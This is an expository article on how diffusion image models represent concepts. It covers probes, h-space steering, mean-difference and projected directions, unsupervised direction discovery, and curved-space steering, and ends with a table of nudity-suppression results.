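# Implicit and explicit concept representations in diffusion models, and how they relate to human meaning

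## What explicit and implicit mean for a concept in a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Most people know the technique from text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Kandinsky, which turn a typed prompt into a picture. The picture usually gets many things right that people have words for. A car comes out red if the prompt asks for red, a smiling woman smiles, and distant hills look distant. Yet the designers trained the network on images and captions only to predict noise, and nobody programmed a variable for redness, smiling or distance.

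A *concept* here is a property of images that people can name and judge present or absent, such as an object, an attribute, a style or a layout. Researchers have looked for concepts in several parts of diffusion models, and they disagree about what they have found. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they use the word "explicit" to mean different things. Telling these meanings apart requires a working knowledge of how the models run.

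### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by spoiling images. Take a training image $x_0$, draw a random number from the standard normal distribution for every pixel value, call the whole collection of draws $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the step number $t$ rises, so $x_t$ is almost the clean image when $t$ is small and almost pure noise when $t$ is large. For example, if $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a pixel value of 0.5 with a noise draw of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

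The network has to work out $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained it on the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the *denoiser*, the network with weights $\theta$ that are adjusted in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of step, image and noise. Text-to-image models add the prompt as a further input. Ho and colleagues left out a weighting from the underlying theory. This made nearly clean images count for less and focused training on the harder task of finding a picture in heavy noise. The formula has no term for redness or anything else a caption might describe.

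According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a perfect denoiser would predict $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$, the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$, weighted by their probability. A prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the clean image. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) computes it by subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ in the right proportion and rescaling: $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. In the example above, (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 returns the original 0.5. When the noise is heavy, many clean images could have produced $x_t$, so their average is blurry. It becomes sharper as the noise decreases.

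Generation runs the process backwards. A program called the sampler starts with pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise present, and the sampler removes part of the predicted noise. These two steps repeat at successively lower noise levels until a clean image remains. Ho and colleagues' sampler also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Many later samplers don't, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the result.

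Running this loop on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that training a powerful pixel-based model often takes hundreds of GPU days. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the *latent*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. Diffusion then runs on latents, and the decoder produces pixels only at the end. In Stable Diffusion v1, an open model built on this scheme, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 values) becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell (16,384 values).

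Most denoisers follow one of two designs. A *U-Net* is a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages, passes it through a narrow middle and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A *diffusion transformer* cuts the latent into patches and sends them as a sequence through a stack of similar blocks, much as a language model does with words. Stable Diffusion v1 uses a U-Net, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses a transformer with 24 blocks. In both designs, every layer outputs numbers called *activations*, and most studies of concepts start from these. The activations at the U-Net's narrow middle, taken over all steps, are called *h-space*.

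A separate network, the *text encoder*, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The denoiser receives these vectors through *cross-attention*. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the U-Net version, in which each image position supplies a query vector and the prompt vectors supply keys and values. The layer compares a position's query with every key and gives the position an average of the values, weighted toward those whose keys match best. A position where the car is taking shape can therefore draw mainly on the vectors for "red" and "car". *Self-attention* applies the same calculation between image positions, which is how the left headlight can come to match the right one. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion v1 has attention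 blocks only at certain resolutions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 largely merges the two operations by passing prompt tokens and image patches through a joint attention layer, where information flows in both directions.

*Classifier-free guidance* controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. During training, engineers blank out the prompt for a fraction of the examples, so that one denoiser learns to work both with and without it. Each sampling step computes both predictions and scales the difference between them by a weight $w$, giving $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$. With $w = 1$ this is the prediction with the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion v1 commonly set $w$ to about 7.5, which makes the image follow the prompt much more closely but reduces variety. Each guided step involves two passes through the network, which produce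 two sets of activations, and a result about one set may not hold for the other.

### One word, three uses

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, test whether a language model can answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while the picture is still forming. Some questions concern what the prompt specified, such as what the person is repairing in "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell". Others concern what the prompt left open. The prompt "capital letter a" gives no colour, but the letter must have one, and in their example it is dark green. They describe such details as information that the prompt does not explicitly specify, so "explicit" here describes the prompt.

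*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion v1 because its makers trained it "without explicit depth information", whereas a later version incorporated depth. Here, "explicit" means that the designers gave a concept a dedicated variable, for example by supplying a depth map, reserving an input for that map, or adding a labelled slider for the concept.

Neuroscientists, by contrast, call information explicit when a simple readout can recover it from the activity of a brain region. This definition concerns the format of activations, which is what most of the research on diffusion models investigates.

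A concept is often explicit in one of the three senses but not in another. A prompt may contain the word "red" while some layer of the denoiser holds the colour in a form that no simple readout can find. The letter's dark green appears in no prompt and may still be easy to read halfway through generation. Depth had no dedicated variable in Stable Diffusion v1, but Chen and colleagues recovered a good estimate of it from the denoiser with a linear map. Even a slider labelled "smile" guarantees little by itself, because the rest of the network might spread smiling over several other variables.

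So it helps to give each use its own word. An attribute is *stated* if the prompt specifies it and *unstated* if the model has to fill it in. Some attributes are always unstated, since no caption settles every detail. A concept is *built in* if the designer created a variable for it. *Explicit*, on its own, means that a simple readout, usually a linear one, recovers the concept directly from activations. A concept is *implicit* if it affects what the model does but can be detected only through further computation or in the model's behaviour.

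### Why readability is the test

Philosophers of mind debated explicitness long before diffusion models existed, and Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) sets out the main positions. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn tied explicitness to physical presence, holding that a mind represents something explicitly if it contains a distinct symbol for it, roughly as a page contains a word. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, doubted that the properties of words carry over to minds. A printed word has a definite place, keeps its meaning when it moves, has a settled meaning, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. The first three properties are hard to find in a network whose units each help represent many things. Kirsh gave priority to the fourth, availability, and held that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed" or used.

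How explicit an encoding is depends on how much work a particular reader must do to use it. For example, "12" and "the cube root of 1,728" refer to the same number, but most readers have to calculate before they can use the longer expression, while someone who has memorized the cubes does not.

Kirsh wanted a more definite criterion than "how much work", and according to Steiner he required that a system be able to read a symbol in constant time, meaning within a fixed limit. Taken literally, this would exclude most sentences, since long sentences take longer to understand than short ones. Steiner thinks a test of access confuses what a system could retrieve with what it is processing now, so that unused knowledge in the connection weights would count as explicit. This objection matters for diffusion models because the weights of Stable Diffusion hold whatever the model learned about cats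 even while it generates an image of a bridge. The definition above avoids the problem because it applies to the activations of a particular run, not to the weights alone.

Other philosophers stopped drawing a sharp line between explicit and implicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) combines a structural requirement with the idea that explicitness varies continuously. Andy Clark, whom Steiner also discusses, proposed two dimensions of explicitness: how easily a system can use a piece of information, and in how many ways.

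Neuroscience has a measurable version of the distinction between explicit and implicit. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) ask why recognising a face is hard when the eye has already taken in all the information needed. They treat each response of the retina as a point in a space of about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries the eye's signal to the brain. As a man called Joe turns his head, his point moves over a curved surface. Another man, Sam, has his own surface. If a flat plane fits between the two surfaces, a very simple rule can tell the men apart by checking which side of the plane a point is on.

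No such plane exists in the retina. The surfaces never meet, but they are crumpled together like two sheets of paper. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with computer models of two faces at 120 by 120 pixels, where mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle their surfaces badly. They wrote that the retina "implicitly contains the information", but in a bad format. The format is much better in the inferotemporal cortex, at the far end of the same visual pathway. Simple linear classifiers can tell an object's category from the firing of cells there within 300 milliseconds of the object's appearance.

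They chose a flat plane because a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold divides its inputs with such a plane. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) accordingly reserves "explicit" for information in a format that downstream neurons could plausibly read in a single step. This reasoning applies fairly well to a denoiser, since its layers also consist largely of weighted sums. If a linear readout finds a concept in one layer, the next layer could also read it in a single step.

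Using a linear readout as the standard for explicitness is still a convention. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that linear decoders can miss information in a more complex format, but when they succeed they reveal something about the format. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a linear readout may be too weak a stand-in for neurons, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too strong, because it has access to every activation while a neuron connects to only some of its neighbours. They compare a badly formatted representation to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who has the key.

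*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the problem with making a decoder as powerful as possible, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". In a chain of processing stages, a later stage adds no information that the earlier one lacked, so a strong enough decoder can find at an early stage whatever can be found at a later one. Such a decoder can identify objects from the retina's activity, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects.

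For a concept to count as explicit in any meaningful sense, there must be a limit on what the decoder that reads it out can do. The need for this limit is especially clear in diffusion models. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished image. A decoder containing a copy of the whole model could therefore use them to report the colour of a car in the image correctly every time, before the first denoising step, but nobody would conclude that the starting noise represents cars.

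### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has just two activations, each is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Here are two ways such a layer could encode whether the finished image will be red.

| Activations | Code A: "red" is the sign of the first | Code B: "red" means both signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | red | red |
| (1, −1) | red | not red |
| (−1, 1) | not red | not red |
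| (−1, −1) | not red | red |

A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and outputs "red" if the total is above zero. For code A, a weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the second, with no offset, gives the right answer in all four cases.

No linear readout can classify all four cases of code B correctly. Let the weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the offset $b$. The output must be positive for red, which occurs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$ must both be positive. Adding these gives $2b > 0$. The output must be zero or less at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so $w_1 - w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b$ must both be zero or less. Adding these gives $2b \le 0$, which contradicts the first result. A linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right. For instance, with both weights at 1 and an offset of −1, it misses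 only (−1, −1).

In practice, a fitted readout would do even worse, no better than chance. Under code B, either activation alone gives no information about redness, so least squares or logistic regression would set both weights to zero.

Together, the two activations still determine whether the image will be red, because their product is 1 for red and −1 for not red. If the next layer computes and stores this product, red becomes explicit in that layer, although the product adds no new information about the image.

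Red is as explicit under code B as under code A for a readout that can multiply activations, but it is implicit for a linear readout. A readout limited to one activation at a time would fail even on some concepts that a linear readout decodes easily, such as brightness spread evenly over a hundred activations. Redness would be harder to decode if it depended on whether an even number of a hundred signs were negative, because the readout would have to combine all hundred to get any information about it. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree, and any claim about it should specify the readout. The linear readout is the usual standard because it takes little compute to fit, resembles what a following layer can do, and can compute little that the layer hasn't already computed.

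### Probes, interventions and steering

Researchers can apply this standard experimentally with a *linear probe*. They record activations from many generations, label the finished images for a concept, and fit a linear classifier or regressor that predicts the label from the activations. They then test it on held-out images.

Chen and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion v1 with 617 generated images. They trained one kind of probe to predict which parts of the picture would belong to the main object and which to the background, using labels from an existing object-detection model. Each probe was a small matrix applied identically at every position of the grid. They trained a separate one for each of the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 sampling steps, so each result shows whether the concept is explicit at a particular layer and step. At the last step the probes reached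 an average overlap score of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights never scored above 0.30. This control is necessary because, with so many activations, some weighted sum may fit the labels by chance.

A linear probe can fail even when all the information is present, as it would on code B. A much stronger readout can recover such information, but its success doesn't show that the information is explicit. Yamamoto and colleagues built a readout that passes activations through a convolutional module into a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. From step 6 of 28, when the decoded picture is still blurred, it answers questions about the final image better than a vision-language model that is given the blurred picture. This is good evidence that the information is present by then,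 but it is unclear how much untangling the language model does, and so whether the details are explicit by the linear standard.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's activations during generation. The prompt and starting noise stay the same, so any difference in the image comes from the change. Probing needs to be followed by interventions because a probe may detect a concept in the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

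*Steering* is the simplest intervention. To strengthen or weaken a concept, it adds a direction $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$, to the activations $h$, giving $h + \lambda v$. Under code A, adding 2 to the first activation makes every image red. Under code B, adding 2 to the second activation turns (1, −1) into a red case but (−1, −1) into one that is not red. However, adding 10 to both activations makes every image red under code B, because both activations become positive and their signs agree. Successful steering with a large $\lambda$ is therefore weak evidence that a concept was explicit.

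Researchers who have applied these tools to diffusion models hold five different views of where a concept such as "red" or "smiling" is located. Some think it is a direction in activation space, shared across many images, so that moving along it makes a face smile more or less. Others think that a layer represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, and that each is a sparse feature, active for only a few inputs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, to separate these features. A third group locates concepts in the denoising process, in how the predictions steer a noisy image from step to step, and these researchers expect to find no stored vector for "red". A fourth group believes that the text encoder has already put most of the meaning into the prompt's vectors when the denoiser receives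 them. A fifth group doubts that training alone produces reliable concepts and wants designers to build them in.

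## The view that concepts are directions in activation space

On this view, some layer of the denoiser has a vector $v$ for a concept such as smiling, and the same $v$ works on faces that were not used to find it. The steering formula $h + \lambda v$ would then describe how the model encodes smiling, as well as being a way to edit pictures.

This view has several testable consequences. Increasing $\lambda$ should broaden the smile. Adding both a smile vector and an age vector should produce an older, smiling face. Adding a random vector of the same length should neither produce a smile nor make the face older.

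Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, pass most of these checks. A GAN turns a random vector into a picture in a single step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) reviews many earlier studies that found directions for pose, age and gender among those vectors. Diffusion models seemed to have nothing comparable.

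### From the starting noise to h-space

Editing a picture by changing the starting noise, $x_T$, works poorly, although $x_T$ was the obvious place to look for concept directions. In a model without prompts and with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, $x_T$ alone determines the picture, just as the random vector does in a GAN. Haas and colleagues also note that gradually blending one starting noise into another gives pictures that change smoothly between the two endpoints. But Park, Kwon and colleagues report in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) that moving $x_T$ along a fixed direction produces "weird changes". Adjusting $x_T$ until the picture matches a text description tends to give distorted images or the wrong edit.

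Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, found a usable space for control in the activations at the narrow middle of the U-Net, which they named h-space. They changed these activations in several trained models and left the weights untouched. For a face model that works on 256 by 256 colour images, h-space at each denoising step is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, or 32,768 numbers in total, compared with 196,608 for the image.

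A photograph has no starting noise, so editing one this way first requires finding an $x_T$ that regenerates it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to run the deterministic sampler backwards from the photograph to obtain this $x_T$, then forwards again with the activations shifted.

### Shifting one half of a sampling step

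A shift in h-space changes the denoiser's noise prediction, and Kwon and colleagues argued that the usual sampling step would then waste most of the change. The reason lies in the structure of the step. Without fresh noise, it has two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

$P_t$ is the predicted clean image, written $\hat{x}_0$ earlier. The direction term, $D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$, adds noise back so that the result has the right noise level for the next step. The same noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ appears in both terms, with a minus sign in $P_t$ and a plus sign in $D_t$.

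Now suppose an edit changes the prediction by $\Delta\epsilon$. If the changed prediction enters both parts, the outcome of the step changes by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.65$ and $\Delta\epsilon$ is 1 at some pixel, the change through $D_t$ is +0.592 and the change through $P_t$ is −0.605, which leaves −0.013. The sampler subtracts a little more noise when it estimates the clean image, then adds almost all of it back. The two changes cancel less completely when the sampler takes bigger steps. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.69 instead, −0.066 remains, about a tenth of the change through $P_t$ alone.

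Kwon and colleagues therefore put the shift into the predicted clean image and kept it out of the direction term:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

They called this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. In the example, the full −0.605 now remains. However, the denoiser has to run twice at every edited step, once with the shift and once without.

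A symmetric shift can still edit an image despite the cancellation. In an ordinary step, the whole prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ is multiplied by the same small coefficient, −0.013 in the example, yet the denoiser turns noise into a face because small changes add up over many steps and affect later predictions. A shift that persists over many steps can add up too. Haas and colleagues applied their shifts to both terms and obtained clear edits with a single pass per step. They found that the asymmetric version amplifies an edit. The case for directions in h-space therefore doesn't depend on the asymmetry.

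The shift also doesn't need to last the whole run. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes the schedule as three intervals: asymmetric steps from the start until a time $t_{\text{edit}}$, ordinary deterministic steps until $t_{\text{boost}}$, and steps with fresh noise from there to the end. The edit is made in the early steps because they settle the broad content, and the fresh noise at the end improves image quality. Kwon and colleagues chose $t_{\text{edit}}$ using a measure of perceived difference between images. A change of style, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character, needs a longer editing interval than adding a smile.

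### Testing h-space

To find a shift for "smiling", Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to encode the edited and unedited pictures, along with two texts, one with the attribute and one without. An optimizer adjusted $\Delta h_t$ until the difference between the picture encodings pointed the same way as the difference between the text encodings. Another term in the loss penalized changes to the rest of the picture. Because optimizing a separate shift for every step is laborious, they also trained a small network that takes $h_t$ and the step number and outputs a shift.

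The tests covered models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* reports that a smile shift in h-space, optimized on one photograph, also made people in other photographs smile. A shift optimized in the same way on the noise prediction distorted the other photographs. Multiplying an h-space shift by two or three strengthened the attribute, and a negative multiple weakened it, although the optimization had not used negative multiples. Adding the shifts for several attributes changed all of them in the same picture. The method could also push church pictures toward "factory" and "temple", which the training data did not include.

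To check consistency across steps, Kwon and colleagues first averaged each step's shift over many images, then averaged those results over the editing steps to get one vector for the whole run. Results stayed similar after each averaging, although the unaveraged shifts gave the best quality. The averages are more important to this view than the best-looking edits, because a network that reads $h_t$ can output a different shift for every face and could succeed even if no shared smile vector existed. It is much harder to explain why a single average works on many faces without such a vector.

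The effect also depended on the layer. Shifts at earlier layers of the U-Net changed the image little, and shifts at later layers either exaggerated the edit or degraded the image.

The reported robustness of h-space to random noise looks less secure than its other reported properties. Kwon and colleagues found that adding random noise there changed the image's content but hardly distorted it. In Haas and colleagues' face model, small random vectors made only minor changes, and larger ones quickly degraded the image. The two groups injected their shifts differently, which may explain some of the difference.

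H-space also lacks some of the information that determines the image. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every denoising step and left all the noise unchanged. Features such as gender switched, but the backgrounds stayed. The U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so a direction in h-space can only represent concepts that pass through the bottleneck.

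### Averages with and without a concept

CLIP isn't needed to find a direction. If a concept really has one, subtracting averages should be enough. Suppose a layer has two activations, and four generated faces give these values:

| Face | Activations |
|---|---|
| Smiling | (3, 1) |
| Smiling | (5, 3) |
| Not smiling | (1, 0) |
| Not smiling | (3, 2) |

The smiling faces have average activations of (4, 2) and the others (2, 1). The difference, $v = (2, 1)$, is the *mean-difference direction*. To make a new face with activations (2, 2) smile, we add $\lambda v$. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the result is (2, 2) + (3, 1.5) = (5, 3.5). Using a negative $\lambda$ removes a smile.

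The subtraction cancels what the two groups share and keeps what differs on average. It yields no direction when a concept lacks linear structure. In the earlier example where red meant that two signs agree, the red cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to zero, as do the other two cases, so the difference is zero. If a mean difference steers well at moderate strength, the concept is probably close to explicit in that layer.

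Haas and colleagues applied this to a face model trained without prompts. They used a classifier to score the generated faces for 40 attributes, then subtracted the average activations of the lowest-scoring faces from those of the highest-scoring faces at each step. This gave working directions for smiling, glasses, age, gender and the angle of the head. The smile direction in h-space stabilized after a few labelled examples. A comparable direction in the starting noise needed more than 200, which suggests that the noise contains the same information in a form that is much harder to use.

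An engineer can do the same calculation outside h-space, by subtracting averages at the output of a cross-attention layer, at a block of a diffusion transformer, or among the vectors that the text encoder produces. This matters for the newer models, which are diffusion transformers and have no narrow middle, and therefore no direct counterpart to h-space.

### Correlated attributes

The mean difference captures everything that differs on average, which may include more than the intended concept. If people with glasses in the training data tend to be older, the glasses direction will also partly encode age.

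Haas and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted part by projection. Given a direction $v_1$ for the wanted attribute and $v_2$ for the unwanted one, they subtracted from $v_1$ its component along $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the smile direction is (2, 1) and the age direction is (0, 2), their product is 2 and the squared length of the age direction is 4, so the corrected smile direction is (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 2) = (2, 0). A similar formula removes several unwanted directions at once.

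To measure the effect, they edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score how much each of five attributes changed. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

| Direction | Intended change, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended change, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
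| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Three of the five original directions changed another attribute more than the intended one. The glasses direction, for example, changed apparent age twice as much as it changed glasses. After projection, every direction had its largest effect on the intended attribute, and Haas and colleagues concluded that a simple linear projection can disentangle the directions.

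That is true of the hat direction, which became fairly specific to hats. It is only partly true of the glasses direction. Projection cut its effect on age from 0.68 to 0.13 but raised its effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. Two vectors can be perpendicular in h-space and still change the same thing in the picture, because the rest of the denoiser is nonlinear. CLIP's scores may also be biased, since it too learned from pictures in which attributes occur together.

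Some of this drift reflects the training data. A face model trained on few images of bearded women may have learned to associate beards with male faces. One of Park and colleagues' beard edits turned a woman into a man, which they attributed to the scarcity of bearded women in the data. Such a direction is evidence about the model's own concept, which is broader than the human concept of a beard, but it works poorly for adding a beard without changing anything else.

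### Finding directions without labels

Experimenters who use labelled examples choose in advance which concepts to look for. A harder test of the view is whether they can find recognizable concepts without naming any beforehand.

Haas and colleagues used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They generated many random faces, recorded the h-space activations and ran the analysis separately at each step. To edit a picture, they shifted its activations along the component with the same rank at every step, such as the third. Several of these components changed pose, gender, age or smiling. Random shifts of the same length changed the pictures very little, so the effects depend on the direction of the shift.

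The components mostly captured changes to the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues took a single image and looked for the small shifts in $h_t$ that would change the denoiser's output most. They found these shifts from the *Jacobian*, a matrix that records how much each output number changes per small change in each input number. Its *singular value decomposition* gives a set of perpendicular input directions, ranked by how much a small step along each one changes the output. The top-ranked directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. When they masked the output so that only one region counted, they obtained edits to that region. Directions found on one face had similar effects on others.

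Park and colleagues worked on the other half of the denoiser, the part that leads from the noisy image $x_t$ to the bottleneck activations $h_t$. Straight-line distance between two noisy images says little about how different they look, since much of it is noise. So they measured a small change $v$ to the noisy image by how far it moves the activations:

$$\lVert v \rVert^2_{\text{pb}} = v^{\top} J^{\top} J\, v$$

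$J$ is the Jacobian of the map from $x_t$ to $h_t$. Mathematicians call this way of measuring distance a *pullback metric* because it carries distances in the space of $h_t$ back to the space of $x_t$.

For a small example, imagine a noisy image with two pixels and a bottleneck with two activations, and let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Brightening both pixels together, by a total length of 1, moves the activations by 2.83. A change of the same length that brightens one pixel and darkens the other moves them by 1.41. These are the largest and smallest movements that a change of length 1 can produce. A singular value decomposition of $J$ returns these two pixel directions, with 2.83 and 1.41 as their singular values, and the matching directions in h-space, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a real 256 by 256 model, the Jacobian has more than six billion entries, so both groups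 used a repeated-multiplication method that finds the leading directions without storing the matrix.

Park and colleagues then edited $x_t$ at a single step and let generation continue normally. Edits along their directions changed age, species, hair, facial expression and the number of storeys in a building. In Stable Diffusion, the directions depended on the prompt used to calculate them. With the prompt "lion", each of the three leading directions moved the picture toward a lion.

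These methods rank directions by variation or by sensitivity, and a person then looks at the edited pictures and supplies a word for each direction. Readers mostly see the directions for which a word exists, which makes the view look better supported than it is. The random controls show that not just any direction would work, but they don't show how many of the leading directions have no word for them.

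### Other steps and other images

The strongest results come from photographs of aligned faces, where the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. When Haas and colleagues ran the same principal component analysis on models trained on churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret.

Park and colleagues measured how this depends on the data and on the stage of generation. For each image, they took the subspace spanned by the leading directions in h-space, then computed the angles between the subspaces of different images. The subspaces were most alike at the first step and became less similar as the noise fell. A direction taken from one face and applied to another gave the expected edit at the first step, but an unsatisfactory one at 60 percent of the full noise schedule ($t = 0.6T$). They also compared subspaces across steps within each model. The subspaces stayed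 similar throughout generation in a model of celebrity faces, but were much less similar in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects.

The timing fits the properties that the directions change. Edits at the first step changed coarse properties such as age and species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed details such as the colour of a nose. A coarse property can plausibly have one direction for all images. But activations are arranged on a spatial grid, so a pattern that reddens one dog's nose will miss the nose of a dog positioned differently in another image.

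This limits Kwon and colleagues' finding of consistency but doesn't contradict it. They mostly edited face attributes, and they applied their averaged vector during the early editing interval, where Park and colleagues also found that directions transfer well. Neither set of results shows that concepts in general have a single direction that is valid at every step and for every image.

Artistic style is a coarse property that seems to last longer. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that, in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations of pictures in different artists' styles form separate clusters at all four noise levels shown, so the styles are easy to tell apart there. The problem of correlated attributes arises again, because the difference between two clusters may reflect an artist's favourite subjects and colours as well as brushwork.

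### Whether activation space is flat

Adding the same vector to every image assumes that the space is flat, so that a direction has the same meaning from any starting point and over any distance. This assumption fails on a curved surface such as a globe, where north is a good local direction everywhere, but a straight line drawn north from Paris soon leaves the ground.

Park and colleagues assumed that h-space is flat, citing Kwon and colleagues' results. They used this assumption to define distances between noisy images, which they treated as points in a curved space. Their edits are therefore weak evidence that h-space is flat. Park and colleagues also reported that some edits in Stable Diffusion produced abrupt changes, and they left open whether transformer-based denoisers have a flat activation space. *RemEdit* (2026) bases its editing method on curved geometry and disputes that linearity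 best explains why edits in h-space are stable.

Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues make a broader criticism in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, proving that a standard way of using pullback metrics on diffusion models is flawed. This method carries distances back from finished images to noise through the deterministic sampler, and the shortest paths it defines always decode to straight lines between images, whatever the data look like. The proof doesn't apply directly to Park and colleagues' metric, which uses a different map, from a noisy image to the bottleneck at one step.

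In *Not All Latent Spaces Are Flat*, Briglia, Facchiano and colleagues (2026) propose the most developed alternative to flat directions, a method for steering text-to-image models called HyCon. They argue that concepts form hierarchies, with "animal" above "dog" and "dog" above "poodle", and that flat space has too little room for a branching tree. Hyperbolic space is curved, and the room in it grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it can hold such a tree with little distortion. In the text encoder they use, general concepts lie near the centre, and each concept has a cone that widens outward and contains its more specific cases. A prompt about a man with coffee should fall where the "man" and "coffee" cones overlap.

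Their procedure adapts the mean difference to a curved space. They encode prompts with and without a concept, find the centre of each group, and take the direction of the shortest path from one centre to the other. They can't simply add a direction from one point of a curved space at another, so they carry it to the new prompt with a rule called *parallel transport*. Then they move the prompt along the curved path by a chosen amount. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, they show a "winter" edit that grows smoothly with strength, whereas the flat version's edit is abrupt or incomplete.

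They also compared HyCon with a flat method, which subtracts part of an embedding along a fixed direction, on prompts designed to produce nudity. The table shows the percentage of images that the detector NudeNet and the model GPT-4o each flagged as unsafe.

| Model | No steering (NudeNet / GPT-4o) | Flat direction | HyCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6 / 49.4 | 30.5 / 19.7 | 26.6 / 17.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.1 / 29.1 | 31.7 / 25.3 | 27.9 / 15.2 |
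| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 50.6 / 32.9 | 7.6 / 12.7 | 6.3 / 5.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 82.3 / 53.2 | 27.9 / 46.8 | 31.7 / 13.9 |

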